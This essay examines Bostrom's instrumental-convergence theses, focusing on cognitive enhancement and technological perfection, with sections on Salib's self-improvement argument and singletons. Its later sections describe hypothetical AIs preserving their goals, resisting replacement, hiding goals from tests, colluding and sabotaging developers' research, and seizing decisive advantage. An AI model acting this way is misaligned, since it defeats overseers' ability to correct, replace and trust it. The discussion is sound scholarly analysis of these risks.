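# Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection as instrumental goals in Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence

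## Final goals, instrumental goals and Bostrom's two theses

Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection are two of five goals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects very different intelligent agents to share. Cognitive enhancement means improving one's own rationality, intelligence or knowledge. Technological perfection means searching for more efficient ways to turn given inputs into outputs one values. Bostrom wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *Minds and Machines* published it in May 2012. He reworked it as chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the prospect of machines that far surpass humans in nearly every field, keeping the title and the order of the five goals. In the book, the goals lead up to a warning. Earlier chapters describe how one project might gain a decisive lead over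 all others, and the next chapter is about whether doom is the default outcome. The paper also contains warnings, but it introduces the goals mainly to help predict what an unfamiliar mind would do.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. A woman who takes the bus to see her brother wants the visit for itself and the bus ride only as a means. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. The AI calculating pi might want a faster processor, but only if it would help produce more digits. Bostrom thinks engineers would find it easier to build an AI with a goal like these than one with human values.

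### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a given level of intelligence, high or low, could "in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". If intelligence and final goals are plotted on axes at right angles ("orthogonal") to each other, nearly every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist. A very clever machine therefore need not care about sensible things. People naturally assume that it would, which Bostrom attributes to their narrow sample of minds. He suggests that human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, where Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours.

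The argument depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Such skill can serve any goal and doesn't imply wisdom or good values. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. The man would therefore prefer great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner. He treats moral truth similarly. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be brilliant at finding means to its goals and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts.

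David Hume's theory of motivation would make the orthogonality thesis easier to defend. If beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire, as Hume held, a machine could not acquire better goals just by learning more. Bostrom accepts this support but does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a highly intelligent agent might never form them, or might have standing desires strong enough to override them. It might even be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at the same institute, later argued for a narrower version of the thesis. He claims that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

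Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis so long as intelligence means only this instrumental skill. They object that warnings about superintelligence rely on a broader notion, the general intelligence of humans, who can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count sand could come to doubt that it was worth doing. The objection weakens the argument for catastrophe more than the case for the two goals, which requires only an agent that is good at finding means. But if greater general intelligence leads agents to reconsider their goals, an agent attached to its present goals has some reason to be wary of becoming more intelligent.

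Bostrom hedges the thesis with "more or less" to allow for possible exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. An agent may also need to have a motivation tied into the way it makes decisions for it to count as having that motivation, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and has "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose.

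An agent whose final goal is to be stupid would want the opposite of cognitive enhancement. Whether such an agent refutes the orthogonality thesis depends on how strongly one reads the thesis. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a strong reading, on which nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak one, on which each such pairing is possible in at least one environment. A highly intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid but couldn't alter itself could stay intelligent indefinitely, so the example doesn't refute the weak reading. Häggström's earlier *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) also examined self-referential problems of this kind, along with challenges from physics, moral realism and the untidiness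 of human motives.

### From unknown ends to predictable means

If nearly any goal can go with high intelligence, knowing that a machine is intelligent tells an observer almost nothing about what it wants. Bostrom thinks prediction is still possible, and he offers three ways of going about it:

- Design: if the programmers can reliably give the agent the goal they intend, an observer who knows their intentions can predict that it will pursue that goal.
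- Inheritance: if engineers make a digital mind by copying a human brain in detail, the copy may keep the motives of the original. Bostrom urges caution here, since the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.
- Convergent instrumental reasons: some means are useful for so many ends that an observer can expect the agent to want them, whatever its ends turn out to be.

Predicting an agent's behaviour from its design or inheritance depends on finding out its final goals, whereas predicting it from convergent reasons can be done without knowing them. Prediction from convergent reasons also becomes more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because an intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes this more exact by representing complete ignorance of an agent's final goals as a random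 draw of goals. An instrumental goal is then convergent if a rational agent with randomly drawn goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. Miller and colleagues compare this to predicting what a stranger wants. We know little about what he cares about, but we can safely guess that he would like to be healthy and to have money.

Such reasoning supports only fairly coarse predictions. An observer could expect a superintelligence to want better technology but have no idea what that technology would be. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might pursue a convergent goal by methods that would never occur to us, possibly exploiting undiscovered physics.

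The orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis are logically independent. Even if orthogonality is true, each goal might require different means, so that the sand counter and the pi calculator would have no use for any of the same things. If orthogonality is instead false and every sufficiently intelligent mind becomes benevolent, more computing power would still be useful for many goals, including benevolent ones.

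The two theses complement each other. The convergence thesis implies that intelligent agents tend by default to pursue certain instrumental goals. As Tarsney explains, the orthogonality thesis means that we can't count on intelligence alone to correct this tendency, for example through a concern for human welfare or an intrinsic aversion to power. Bostrom uses his pi calculator example to argue that nobody should assume that a superintelligence will have humane values, or that one with a harmless-sounding goal will leave people alone.

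The two theses can also conflict. Miller and colleagues describe an agent surrounded by powerful rivals who can partly observe its goals. Such an agent may do better, by the standard of its original goals, if it visibly rewrites them so that others can trust its promises or fear its threats. Under fierce enough competition, they argue, agents that began with different final goals might end up with nearly the same ones. Instrumental reasons would then have narrowed the variety of final goals that orthogonality allows. They grant that none of this applies to an agent far more powerful than everything around it, which is the case on which Bostrom's boldest predictions depend.

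### What the convergence thesis claims

Bostrom claims that attaining certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these instrumental goals.

A convergent instrumental goal must be useful for many different final goals and in many different situations. Something can meet one of these conditions without the other. A passport helps with almost any errand abroad but is no help to someone who never leaves home. A better tally counter would help the sand counter on every beach in the world, but hardly anyone else would want it. In a commentary on the book chapter, published by the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), John Danaher compares convergent goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good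 tricks" in evolution. One such trick is eyesight, which has evolved repeatedly in separate lineages because it is useful in nearly every environment. Danaher points out that Bostrom's claim is broader, since evolution has a single overarching end across many environments, whereas Bostrom lets the ends vary too.

Bostrom does not say how wide a "wide range" of goals is, and he proposes no way of weighting possible goals against one another. His wording about which agents would pursue the instrumental goals also varies. Just before stating the thesis in the paper, he writes of goals that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue, but the thesis itself refers only to "many intelligent agents". In the book's version, as Danaher quotes it for the IEET, the likely pursuers are "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". "Broad spectrum" suggests variety more than number, since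 a million copies of one program would be many agents but a very narrow spectrum. "Situated" brings the agent's circumstances into the conclusion, whereas the paper mentioned situations only in the premise. Neither change settles how many agents the thesis covers, but the later wording makes it clearer that the answer depends on the agents' circumstances.

In the instrumental convergence thesis, the word "implying" links a claim about usefulness to a claim about pursuit, and the thesis depends heavily on that inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims. He calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about behaviour Goal Pursuit, and he argues that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish.

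### The five goals

Bostrom discusses five instrumental goals, in this order:

1. Self-preservation: an agent that is still around in the future can go on working for its goals.
2. Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to serve its present final goals later if it still has them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them.
3. Cognitive enhancement: a more rational, more intelligent or better-informed agent tends to make better decisions.
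4. Technological perfection: better tools and methods give an agent more of what it values from the same inputs.
5. Resource acquisition: with mature technology, an agent could put matter, energy, space and time to use for almost any goal.

Bostrom names exceptions to the instrumental goals he describes. He considers goal-content integrity in a sense more fundamental than survival, but even so, an agent has reason to adopt a new final goal when it can gain by letting others see the change.

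Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection both concern how much an agent can achieve with what it has. A human can buy a better plough without becoming more intelligent, but the distinction is less clear for software. Bostrom's first example of technological perfection is a program that wants more efficient algorithms so that its mental functions run faster, which could equally count as cognitive enhancement. Later writers have tended to merge the categories. Tarsney treats information, resources and cognitive enhancement as ways for an agent to increase its power, while noting that power plays little explicit part in Bostrom's paper.

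### Omohundro's drives

The idea predates 2012, and Bostrom credits two "pioneering papers" by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro posted the better known one, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), online in November 2007 and published it in a conference volume in February 2008. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will show certain drives, by which he means tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He lists self-improvement first, together with a drive in such systems to model their own operation, followed by drives to clarify goals, to behave like a rational economic agent, to protect those goals from modification, to avoid harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

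Omohundro's list covers much of the same ground as Bostrom's five goals but divides it differently. Self-improvement, as Omohundro (2009) describes it in *AGI-08 Talk*, includes changes to a system's hardware as well as its software, so it covers all of Bostrom's cognitive enhancement and some of his technological perfection. Omohundro lists rationality as a separate drive, whereas Bostrom makes it part of cognitive enhancement. Omohundro has no separate drive for technology. The closest is the efficient use of resources, or perhaps the "efficiency" and "creativity" that appear among the four drives in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro also makes the stronger claim. In the talk he calls self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and expects an intelligent system to treat any barrier against it as a problem to solve, whereas Bostrom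 allows for agents that have no use for more intelligence.

Bostrom concedes that "drive" is short and evocative, but he avoids the word because it suggests a felt urge that willpower may sometimes resist. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with most other plans. An AI could likewise set about making itself more intelligent without any craving to do so.

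## Cognitive enhancement: when an agent has reason to become smarter

An agent that reasons better will tend to make better decisions, which make it more likely to achieve its final goal. Bostrom therefore infers that many types of intelligent agent would want to improve their own rationality and intelligence. He expects them to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. The argument applies to almost any final goal. An AI calculating pi gets more digits if it discovers a faster formula, and one counting grains of sand finishes sooner if it notices a flaw in its method.

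But better reasoning doesn't always change an agent's decisions, and when it does, the gain may be worth less than the resources the improvement required. Decision theorists have a standard way to calculate how much an agent should give up to know more.

### What information is worth

The value of a piece of information to an agent is how much having it would increase the expected utility of the best decision the agent could make. Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

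Suppose an agent must choose between two acts. Act A yields 60 units of whatever the agent values, for certain. Act B yields either 100 units or nothing, with equal chance, so it averages 50. If the agent knows only this, it should choose A. Now suppose it can find out how B would turn out before it chooses. Half the time it will learn that B yields 100 and choose B; otherwise it will choose A and get 60. It can now expect 80 units instead of 60, so the information is worth 20 units. The gain is the same whether the units are digits of pi, grains of sand or lives saved.

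At a price of 25 units, the agent would do better not to buy the information, since that would leave it with 55 on average. If a reliable adviser will tell it B's outcome for free, being able to work out the outcome itself adds nothing, because the agent can already expect 80. Information is also worthless if it could not change the decision. For example, if A yielded 100 for certain, the agent would have no reason to investigate B.

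Most information is imperfect. A forecast of B that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 10 units. The agent takes B after a favourable forecast, averaging 80, and A after an unfavourable one, getting 60, for an overall average of 70 instead of the 60 it would get by always taking A. A forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because B then averages 60 after a favourable forecast, no better than A. The same reasoning applies to intelligence. An agent may already have all the facts that determine B's outcome but be too slow or too muddled to work it out. It might then gain nothing from becoming a slightly better forecaster, but would gain a good deal from becoming a much better one.

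### When an agent can do without

Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might not want to be more rational, more intelligent or better informed, one of which concerns consistency. Suppose a man is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it won't. He will think 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells him both takes £1.20 and pays out £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book and use it to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Bostrom replies that this gives agents no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. Someone who expects to meet no cunning bookmakers, or who never bets, has little to lose, and he saves the effort of checking his beliefs against one another. But avoiding bets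 gives only limited protection, because ordinary choices can resemble them. A farmer with the same beliefs about the weather might overpay for both drainage and irrigation.

An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence or knowledge of its own. Unless the advice is very good, though, the agent still gains from knowing more. If the adviser in the example were right only 80 per cent of the time, the agent could expect 70, and knowing B's outcome for certain would be worth another 10. The agent also needs enough intelligence to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

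Intelligence and knowledge also take time and effort to acquire, and then they take up storage and processing. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock and cements itself there permanently. It then needs to process less information, and it digests part of its own brain. The brain was useful while the larva was looking for a rock, so the value of intelligence can change with an agent's situation even if nothing else about the agent does.

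Some agents prefer not to know certain things. A reader of detective novels may have a final goal of being surprised by the ending, and looking it up would defeat that goal. Others have strategic reasons for ignorance. A court may prefer jurors who have read nothing about the case, so someone who wants to serve on the jury has a reason to avoid the newspapers. Bostrom thinks these considerations often apply to humans.

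### Why information "never" has negative value

Bostrom explains in a footnote that the value of information is never negative in the formal models. The classic result is a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines two years earlier. It holds that costless evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. Bostrom adds that the models rely on idealisations that are often false in the real world, so a real agent might still have reason to prefer ignorance.

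The usual explanation, which *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) repeats, is that an agent can always ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway. If it cannot ignore the information, it may be worse off. Suppose the agent choosing between A and B receives a forecast no better than a coin toss and must act on it. Half the time it takes A and gets 60, and the other half it takes B and averages 50. Its expected payoff is therefore 55, compared with 60 without the forecast.

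One idealisation that Bostrom mentions is that knowledge has no final value, good or bad, which is false for the reader of detective novels. Another is that other agents cannot see what an agent knows. Suppose a partner will add 30 units to the proceeds of act A, but only if it can see that the agent doesn't know how B will turn out, because an informed agent would abandon A whenever B was going to yield 100. By staying ignorant, the agent gets 90 for certain. If it openly learns B's outcome, even for free, the partner withdraws and the agent can expect only 80, which is 10 less. If it could learn the outcome secretly, it could expect 95, so the loss comes entirely from being transparent.

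*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further conditions for Good's theorem. The agent's choice must not affect how likely the states of the world are, a condition that can fail when other agents respond to what it does. The agent must also be dynamically consistent, meaning roughly that it will later carry out the plan it now thinks best. An agent whose goals changed as it became better informed would fail this condition, and might use its new knowledge effectively for purposes it does not have now.

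### The first superintelligence

Bostrom considers an agent that has fairly unbounded final goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. It could then gain a decisive advantage and shape the future of Earth-originating life, along with all the cosmic resources within reach, according to its preferences. Bostrom argues that "at least in this special case", a rational agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement.

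The goals have to be fairly unbounded because an easily satisfied agent has little use for such power. The sand on Boracay is finite, and once the sand counter has a reliable total, control of a galaxy would add almost nothing. The agent might keep checking its count, but each check would be worth much less than the one before. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the paper that an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could likewise keep verifying its work forever if doing so had no downside. The pi calculator, by contrast, could use every additional computer to calculate more digits.

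Being first matters because rivals could take the resources or block the agent's plans. An agent that became superintelligent after others would still benefit, but it might find few resources left to claim. The agent must also have a realistic route to superintelligence. If its improvements were likely to stall at a modest level, their only value would be somewhat better decisions.

### Salib's objection

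An agent that makes itself smarter may end up with different goals, so cognitive enhancement can conflict with goal-content integrity, the agent's reason to preserve its present final goals. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark asks whether you would accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would make you want to kill your loved ones. He finds it plausible that an AI would try to become more capable while keeping its goals.

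In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that most AIs could count on doing both. He argues that an AI has the same standard reasons to fear a smarter version of itself as humans have to fear a smarter AI. He imagines an AI that makes paperclips and is considering whether to build a more capable successor. If it tells the successor to collect steel, the successor may dismantle the first AI's hardware. Giving the successor a copy of its own goal could be just as bad. If the first AI wants to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal will want to make its own paperclips and will compete with the first AI.

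The first AI could train its successor by rewarding it for the same paperclips, but the successor might still learn a different goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Similarly, a paperclip AI that had come to value bending metal might train a successor that valued casting it. The successor would make more paperclips but fail to pursue what the first AI valued.

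Salib concludes that the AI would face much the same alignment problem as human developers, who also need to make a more capable system pursue their goals. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as a special kind of principal–agent problem, in which the initial agent decides exactly what its successor will be like but the successor is much more intelligent. The initial agent may not fully understand its own goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that enhancement may also make an agent's future choices harder for it to predict.

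Self-improvement can still be worthwhile when an agent is not certain that its goals will survive. Suppose an agent expects 60 units of value if it stays as it is, 100 from an improved version with the same goals, and nothing from one with different goals. It should go ahead if it thinks its goals have more than a 60 per cent chance of surviving. If the improved version could achieve a million units, as it might in Bostrom's special case, even a chance of one in ten thousand would be enough. The agent might do better by waiting until it could improve those odds, but waiting longer increases the risk that a rival becomes the first superintelligence.

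The objection also assumes that an agent has reason to keep its goals, and this has exceptions too. Bostrom notes that an agent might discard part of a complicated goal if storing and processing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth. An agent might also have a final goal of becoming a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one. Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals at all. If they are right, an agent that risks its goals by enhancing itself is not necessarily making a mistake.

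### Direct self-modification

Several commenters on a shorter version of the paper, posted on the Alignment Forum, objected that an AI need not build a successor because it could improve itself directly, in small steps, checking its goals as it went and restoring a backup if anything went wrong. Salib answers that a modified AI, like a new one, could fail to share the original's goals. It would then avoid restoring the backup in order to preserve its new goals. The original might predict the change and stop in time, but he doubts that it could do so reliably without being able to interpret its own code. In the podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja 2024), he gives the example of an AI that adds parameters to its own network and continues training. It might begin as a paperclip maximiser and end up tampering with the software that keeps its score.

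This is a good answer to an AI that plans to inspect itself after the change. It is less convincing if the original AI stays in charge and tests a modified copy in isolation, although a clever copy might hide its goals.

Formal work suggests that the safety of self-modification depends largely on the agent's foresight and skill. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that the option of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current goals. Their analysis assumes a perfect optimiser. In the model in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), self-modification can cause an agent that optimises imperfectly to drift exponentially from its original goals, whereas inaccurate knowledge alone does not cause this.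 *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as an open question how well such requirements hold up when systems based on language models revise themselves repeatedly.

Some improvements seem much safer than others. Wei Dai, one of the commenters, wrote that if he were a mind running on silicon, he would happily accept faster processors and more memory, then add a calculator or a search engine before changing his core algorithms. Salib agrees that such changes carry less risk, but thinks they are less likely to transform what an AI can do. In the full paper, he adds that exact copies of an AI might compete with one another, and that a very large increase in speed alone might change an AI's priorities.

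The concession matters because Bostrom's idea of cognitive enhancement includes knowledge as well as intelligence. An AI can look up a fact without retraining the network that contains its goals. Faster algorithms, which Bostrom counts as technology, may be nearly as safe if they produce the same results. Salib's objection is strongest against deep changes to how an AI thinks, which a rapid rise to superintelligence might well require.

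### Solving alignment first

An AI that knew how to pass on its goals could improve itself without this worry. Salib accepts this and argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: recognising the danger, improving themselves, and aligning the improved version. He expects them in that order. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must already understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue them in unexpected ways, and that is most of what it needs to recognise the danger. He expects alignment to come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. He points out that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

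Salib therefore predicts that AIs, if the choice is theirs, will plateau at roughly human-level ability while they work on alignment. The pause might be long or short. In the earlier example, if the agent thought its goals had an even chance of surviving, finding out beforehand whether they would survive would be worth 20 units. Such an AI would have a strong reason to study alignment, and might find the problem easier than humans do. The difficulties Salib describes arise largely because current systems learn their goals in training and store them across billions of parameters. An AI with a short, explicitly written goal, such as calculating pi, might be able to copy it exactly. Solving alignment for itself would not make the AI safer for people, because it would be preserving its own goals, not theirs.

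### Improvement by human developers

AI developers may improve an AI whether or not it wants them to. Salib said in the 2024 podcast that the leading laboratories were deliberately building models to help with AI research, and developers now use their models to help create the next ones. He acknowledges in his paper that competition may push developers to continue even if they understand the risks. He suggests that a few AIs capable of self-improvement might cooperate to resist, perhaps by showing one another their code, and might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. They would have another reason to resist, because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

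If human developers do the improving, Salib could still be right that the AI has reason not to improve itself. But declining to change protects the AI's goals only if the developers would otherwise leave it alone. Suppose the AI expects them to replace it soon with a model that has different goals, so doing nothing has an expected value of 20 units instead of 60. It should then improve itself if its goals have more than a 20 per cent chance of surviving the improvement.

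## Technological perfection: what counts as better, and for whom

An agent that hesitates to alter its own mind can still improve its tools. Technological perfection means seeking more efficient ways to turn inputs into valued outputs. It includes physical engineering as well as faster algorithms, which also count as cognitive enhancement. Bostrom suggests that an agent whose goal requires building things might want engineering that lets it make a wider range of structures more quickly and reliably, with less energy and fewer or cheaper materials.

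In his commentary for the IEET, Danaher suggests that an AI, being a piece of technology already, would try to build new technology into itself. If so, the two goals overlap further. Omohundro (2007) had earlier put algorithms and physical engineering, including making structures with atomic precision, under one "efficiency" drive. The overlap is a problem only if someone counts the same improvement as evidence of two separate tendencies. Much engineering, such as making a stronger alloy, falls outside the overlap because it doesn't improve cognition.

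### When a better tool pays for itself

Bostrom weighs a technology's benefits against what it takes to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with the technology already in use. Suppose an agent needs one unit of materials for each unit of output. A tool would cut that by 10 per cent, but obtaining, learning and integrating it would take 30 units of materials in total. The tool saves materials overall only if the agent makes more than 300 units of output. An agent that wants 200 would use 210 units of materials with the tool and 200 without it, while one that wants 1,000 would use 930 instead of 1,000. If learning and integration took another 20 units, the threshold would rise to 500.

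Further improvements are harder to justify. Another tool at the same price that saved 10 per cent of the remaining materials would save only 0.09 units each time, and the agent would have to make more than 333 units to recover the cost. An agent that wanted 320 units should buy only the first tool. "Perfection" is therefore slightly misleading, because an agent with a limited goal has reason to improve its technology only until the next improvement would cost more than it saves.

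An agent with an unlimited goal never runs out of things to make, but it may be short of materials. If it has only 200 units, acquiring the tool leaves it with 170, enough to make 189 units of output, which is fewer than it could have made without the tool. If it has 1,000 units, it can make about 1,078 with the tool.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, makes a similar argument about a robot that wants to win chess games. Improving its search algorithm uses resources once but benefits the robot for the rest of its life, so it gains more by making the improvement sooner. This is right for a robot that expects to play for years, but less so for one that will soon stop. Waiting can also make sense if someone else is improving the technology or making it cheaper in the meantime.

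### The loom and the weavers

Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, works out the break-even point of a real machine, the power loom. Edmund Cartwright patented one in the 1780s and invested about £30,000 in it, but never made it profitable. William Horrocks succeeded with a design he patented in 1803, although its shuttle crossed the cloth only about 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. Mill owners could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and they paid the women who operated it less than hand weavers earned. A new machine for preparing the yarn also allowed each operator, with an assistant, to run two looms.

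The power loom's efficiency depended on the price of the labour it replaced. Allen calculates that the loom needed a speed of 38 to return 15 per cent on the investment, close to what Horrocks achieved. The threshold was low because hand weavers were then very well paid. If they had earned only a building labourer's wage, the loom would have needed a speed of about 64, which looms did not reach until 1822. In Ulster, where wages were lower, linen manufacturers still relied on hand weaving in the 1840s, when power looms had already put Britain's cotton hand weavers out of business. They switched to power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had pushed wages up.

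Bostrom uses the loom to show that whether a technology counts as better also depends on who is judging. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the Luddite handloom weavers, who expected the machines to make their skills obsolete, may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that a hand weaver's average weekly wage fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, a drop of more than half after adjusting for prices. Power looms can hardly explain all of this early fall, since Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820, compared with 240,000 hand weavers. By 1833 it had at least 100,000 power looms, and wages had fallen further.

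Earlier machines had made the weavers prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Plentiful, cheap yarn made weavers scarce and raised their pay, while women who had spun at home lost their work.

The weavers objected mainly to other people's power looms. A weaver who alone owned one would have done well, but few could have afforded to compete. The smallest efficient mill in Allen's calculations had 100 looms and cost about £4,500, nearly ninety years of a weaver's wages at the 1806 rate. The example therefore explains why an agent might oppose the spread of a technology more than why it might refuse the technology for itself. An AI might likewise want to have a technology and keep others from having it.

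### Is the claim true by definition?

Bostrom concludes that technological perfection is a widely convergent goal only in a special sense, in which one considers a technology in a particular social setting and judges its costs and benefits by a specified agent's final values. This covers the case of the weavers, but it makes the claim hard to refute. If "better technology" means whatever serves an agent's final values after costs, then of course the agent has a reason to want it. An agent that turned down a new machine would not be a counterexample, because the machine would not have been better for that agent.

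The claim still has some content. It implies that worthwhile improvements remain to be found, which is not true by definition. An agent that had already found them all would have no reason to do research. It also implies that the same improvements would serve many different goals, which is plausible for cheap energy or fast computers but false for a better way of counting sand. Finally, the costs and benefits lead to testable predictions. Agents should invest more in technology when they have more to make, more resources to make it from, or more expensive inputs to save, and Ulster's linen manufacturers behaved as this predicts.

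None of this shows how far an agent would go in improving its technology. Thorstad similarly argues that even if many agents are likely to pursue power, they may not pursue very much of it.

### What a singleton would develop

The weavers and the mill owners judged the loom by different interests, but a superintelligent singleton would judge a technology only by its own final values. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a sufficiently powerful machine.

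Bostrom's claim about technology is strongest for a machine whose plans no competitor could undercut or block. It could use each invention in production across a whole planet, so if its goal were large enough, most useful inventions would return many times the resources spent developing them. Bostrom thinks such a machine would have reason to perfect the technologies that helped it shape the world as it preferred.

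But having no rivals also removes one of the usual reasons for developing technology. A singleton has no arms race to win, and nobody will overtake it if it stagnates. Its reasons must come from its own goals, and not every singleton has a single set of goals. Bostrom allows for one that contains many independent agents, as a liberal democracy does, and in such a world groups could still come into conflict over a new loom.

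Bostrom expects a superintelligent singleton to develop ways of colonising space, probably including von Neumann probes, automatic spaceships that repair and copy themselves. He also thinks that molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things with molecular precision, would serve an extremely wide range of final goals, unless the singleton found an even more capable manufacturing method.

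In a footnote, Bostrom turns the question round and gives five reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped:

1. It foresees no use for the technology. A singleton that wanted only to calculate pi would not need better perfume.
2. The technology would cost too much for what it was likely to yield, perhaps because the singleton discounts the future heavily. Suppose an invention costs 30 units now and yields 100 in fifty years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, that return is worth about 61 units today, but at 5 per cent it is worth only about 9.
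3. One of its final values rules out that line of development. A singleton that valued an untouched Moon for its own sake would not develop machines to mine it.
4. It is not certain that it will remain stable. Bostrom's example is a world government that avoids technologies useful to rebels, even if they also have good uses. It might also avoid making weapons of mass destruction easy to produce, in case it later dissolved.
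5. It has made a binding commitment. While it still had rivals, it might have promised never to build a certain weapon in return for their surrender, and bound itself so firmly that it could not go back on its word.

The worry about stability could apply to von Neumann probes. After many generations of copying, some probes might have different goals from the singleton that launched the first one, and they could become its rivals. By Bostrom's definition, a world government is not a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach. A cautious singleton might therefore delay its probes until it could copy its goals reliably. Salib expects the problem of copying goals reliably to delay self-improvement too.

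### Technology and resources

Technology and resource acquisition, the last of Bostrom's five goals, make each other more valuable. In the earlier example, the tool was worth buying for an agent with 1,000 units of materials but not for one with 200. The tool also makes materials more valuable. Suppose another unit of materials costs the equivalent of 1.05 units of output. An agent without the tool could make only one unit of output from it and should not buy it, but an agent with the tool could make 1.11 and should.

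Technology can also turn useless things into resources. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI that makes paperclips and, with its present methods, can use only certain metals and machines. If it invests in technology that lets it make paperclips from other materials, it gains a reason to acquire those as well. If technology can make every resource usable, the AI's best choice is the least technology that does so. It would have a reason to develop more only if that also let it make more paperclips from the same material.

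Bostrom expects mature technology to make resources much easier to obtain and more useful. If no other intelligent life was there, an agent could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe by building and launching one successful probe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to calculate better plans for the planet and to defend it.

A high discount rate might dissuade an agent from developing the probe, but Bostrom argues that it would not later stop the expansion. The resources a probe might gather in a hundred million years are worth almost nothing to such an agent today, but sending the probe also takes almost no resources. Agents without such efficient methods may find that acquiring more resources is not worth what it would use up.

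### Rivals and unforeseen methods

The case for expansion is weaker if rival superintelligences have already claimed the resources within reach. Omohundro therefore expects agents to hurry to claim resources before their rivals do. But a race can waste much of the prize, and in his paper on singletons Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which competing colonists burn up the resources of space.

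An agent that only suspects it has powerful rivals must also take them into account. It might think it is probably living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and its reasons for developing technology would then depend on what it thought the simulation was for. Bostrom says that nobody yet fully understands these strategic considerations, and that they may significantly qualify all his examples of convergent goals.

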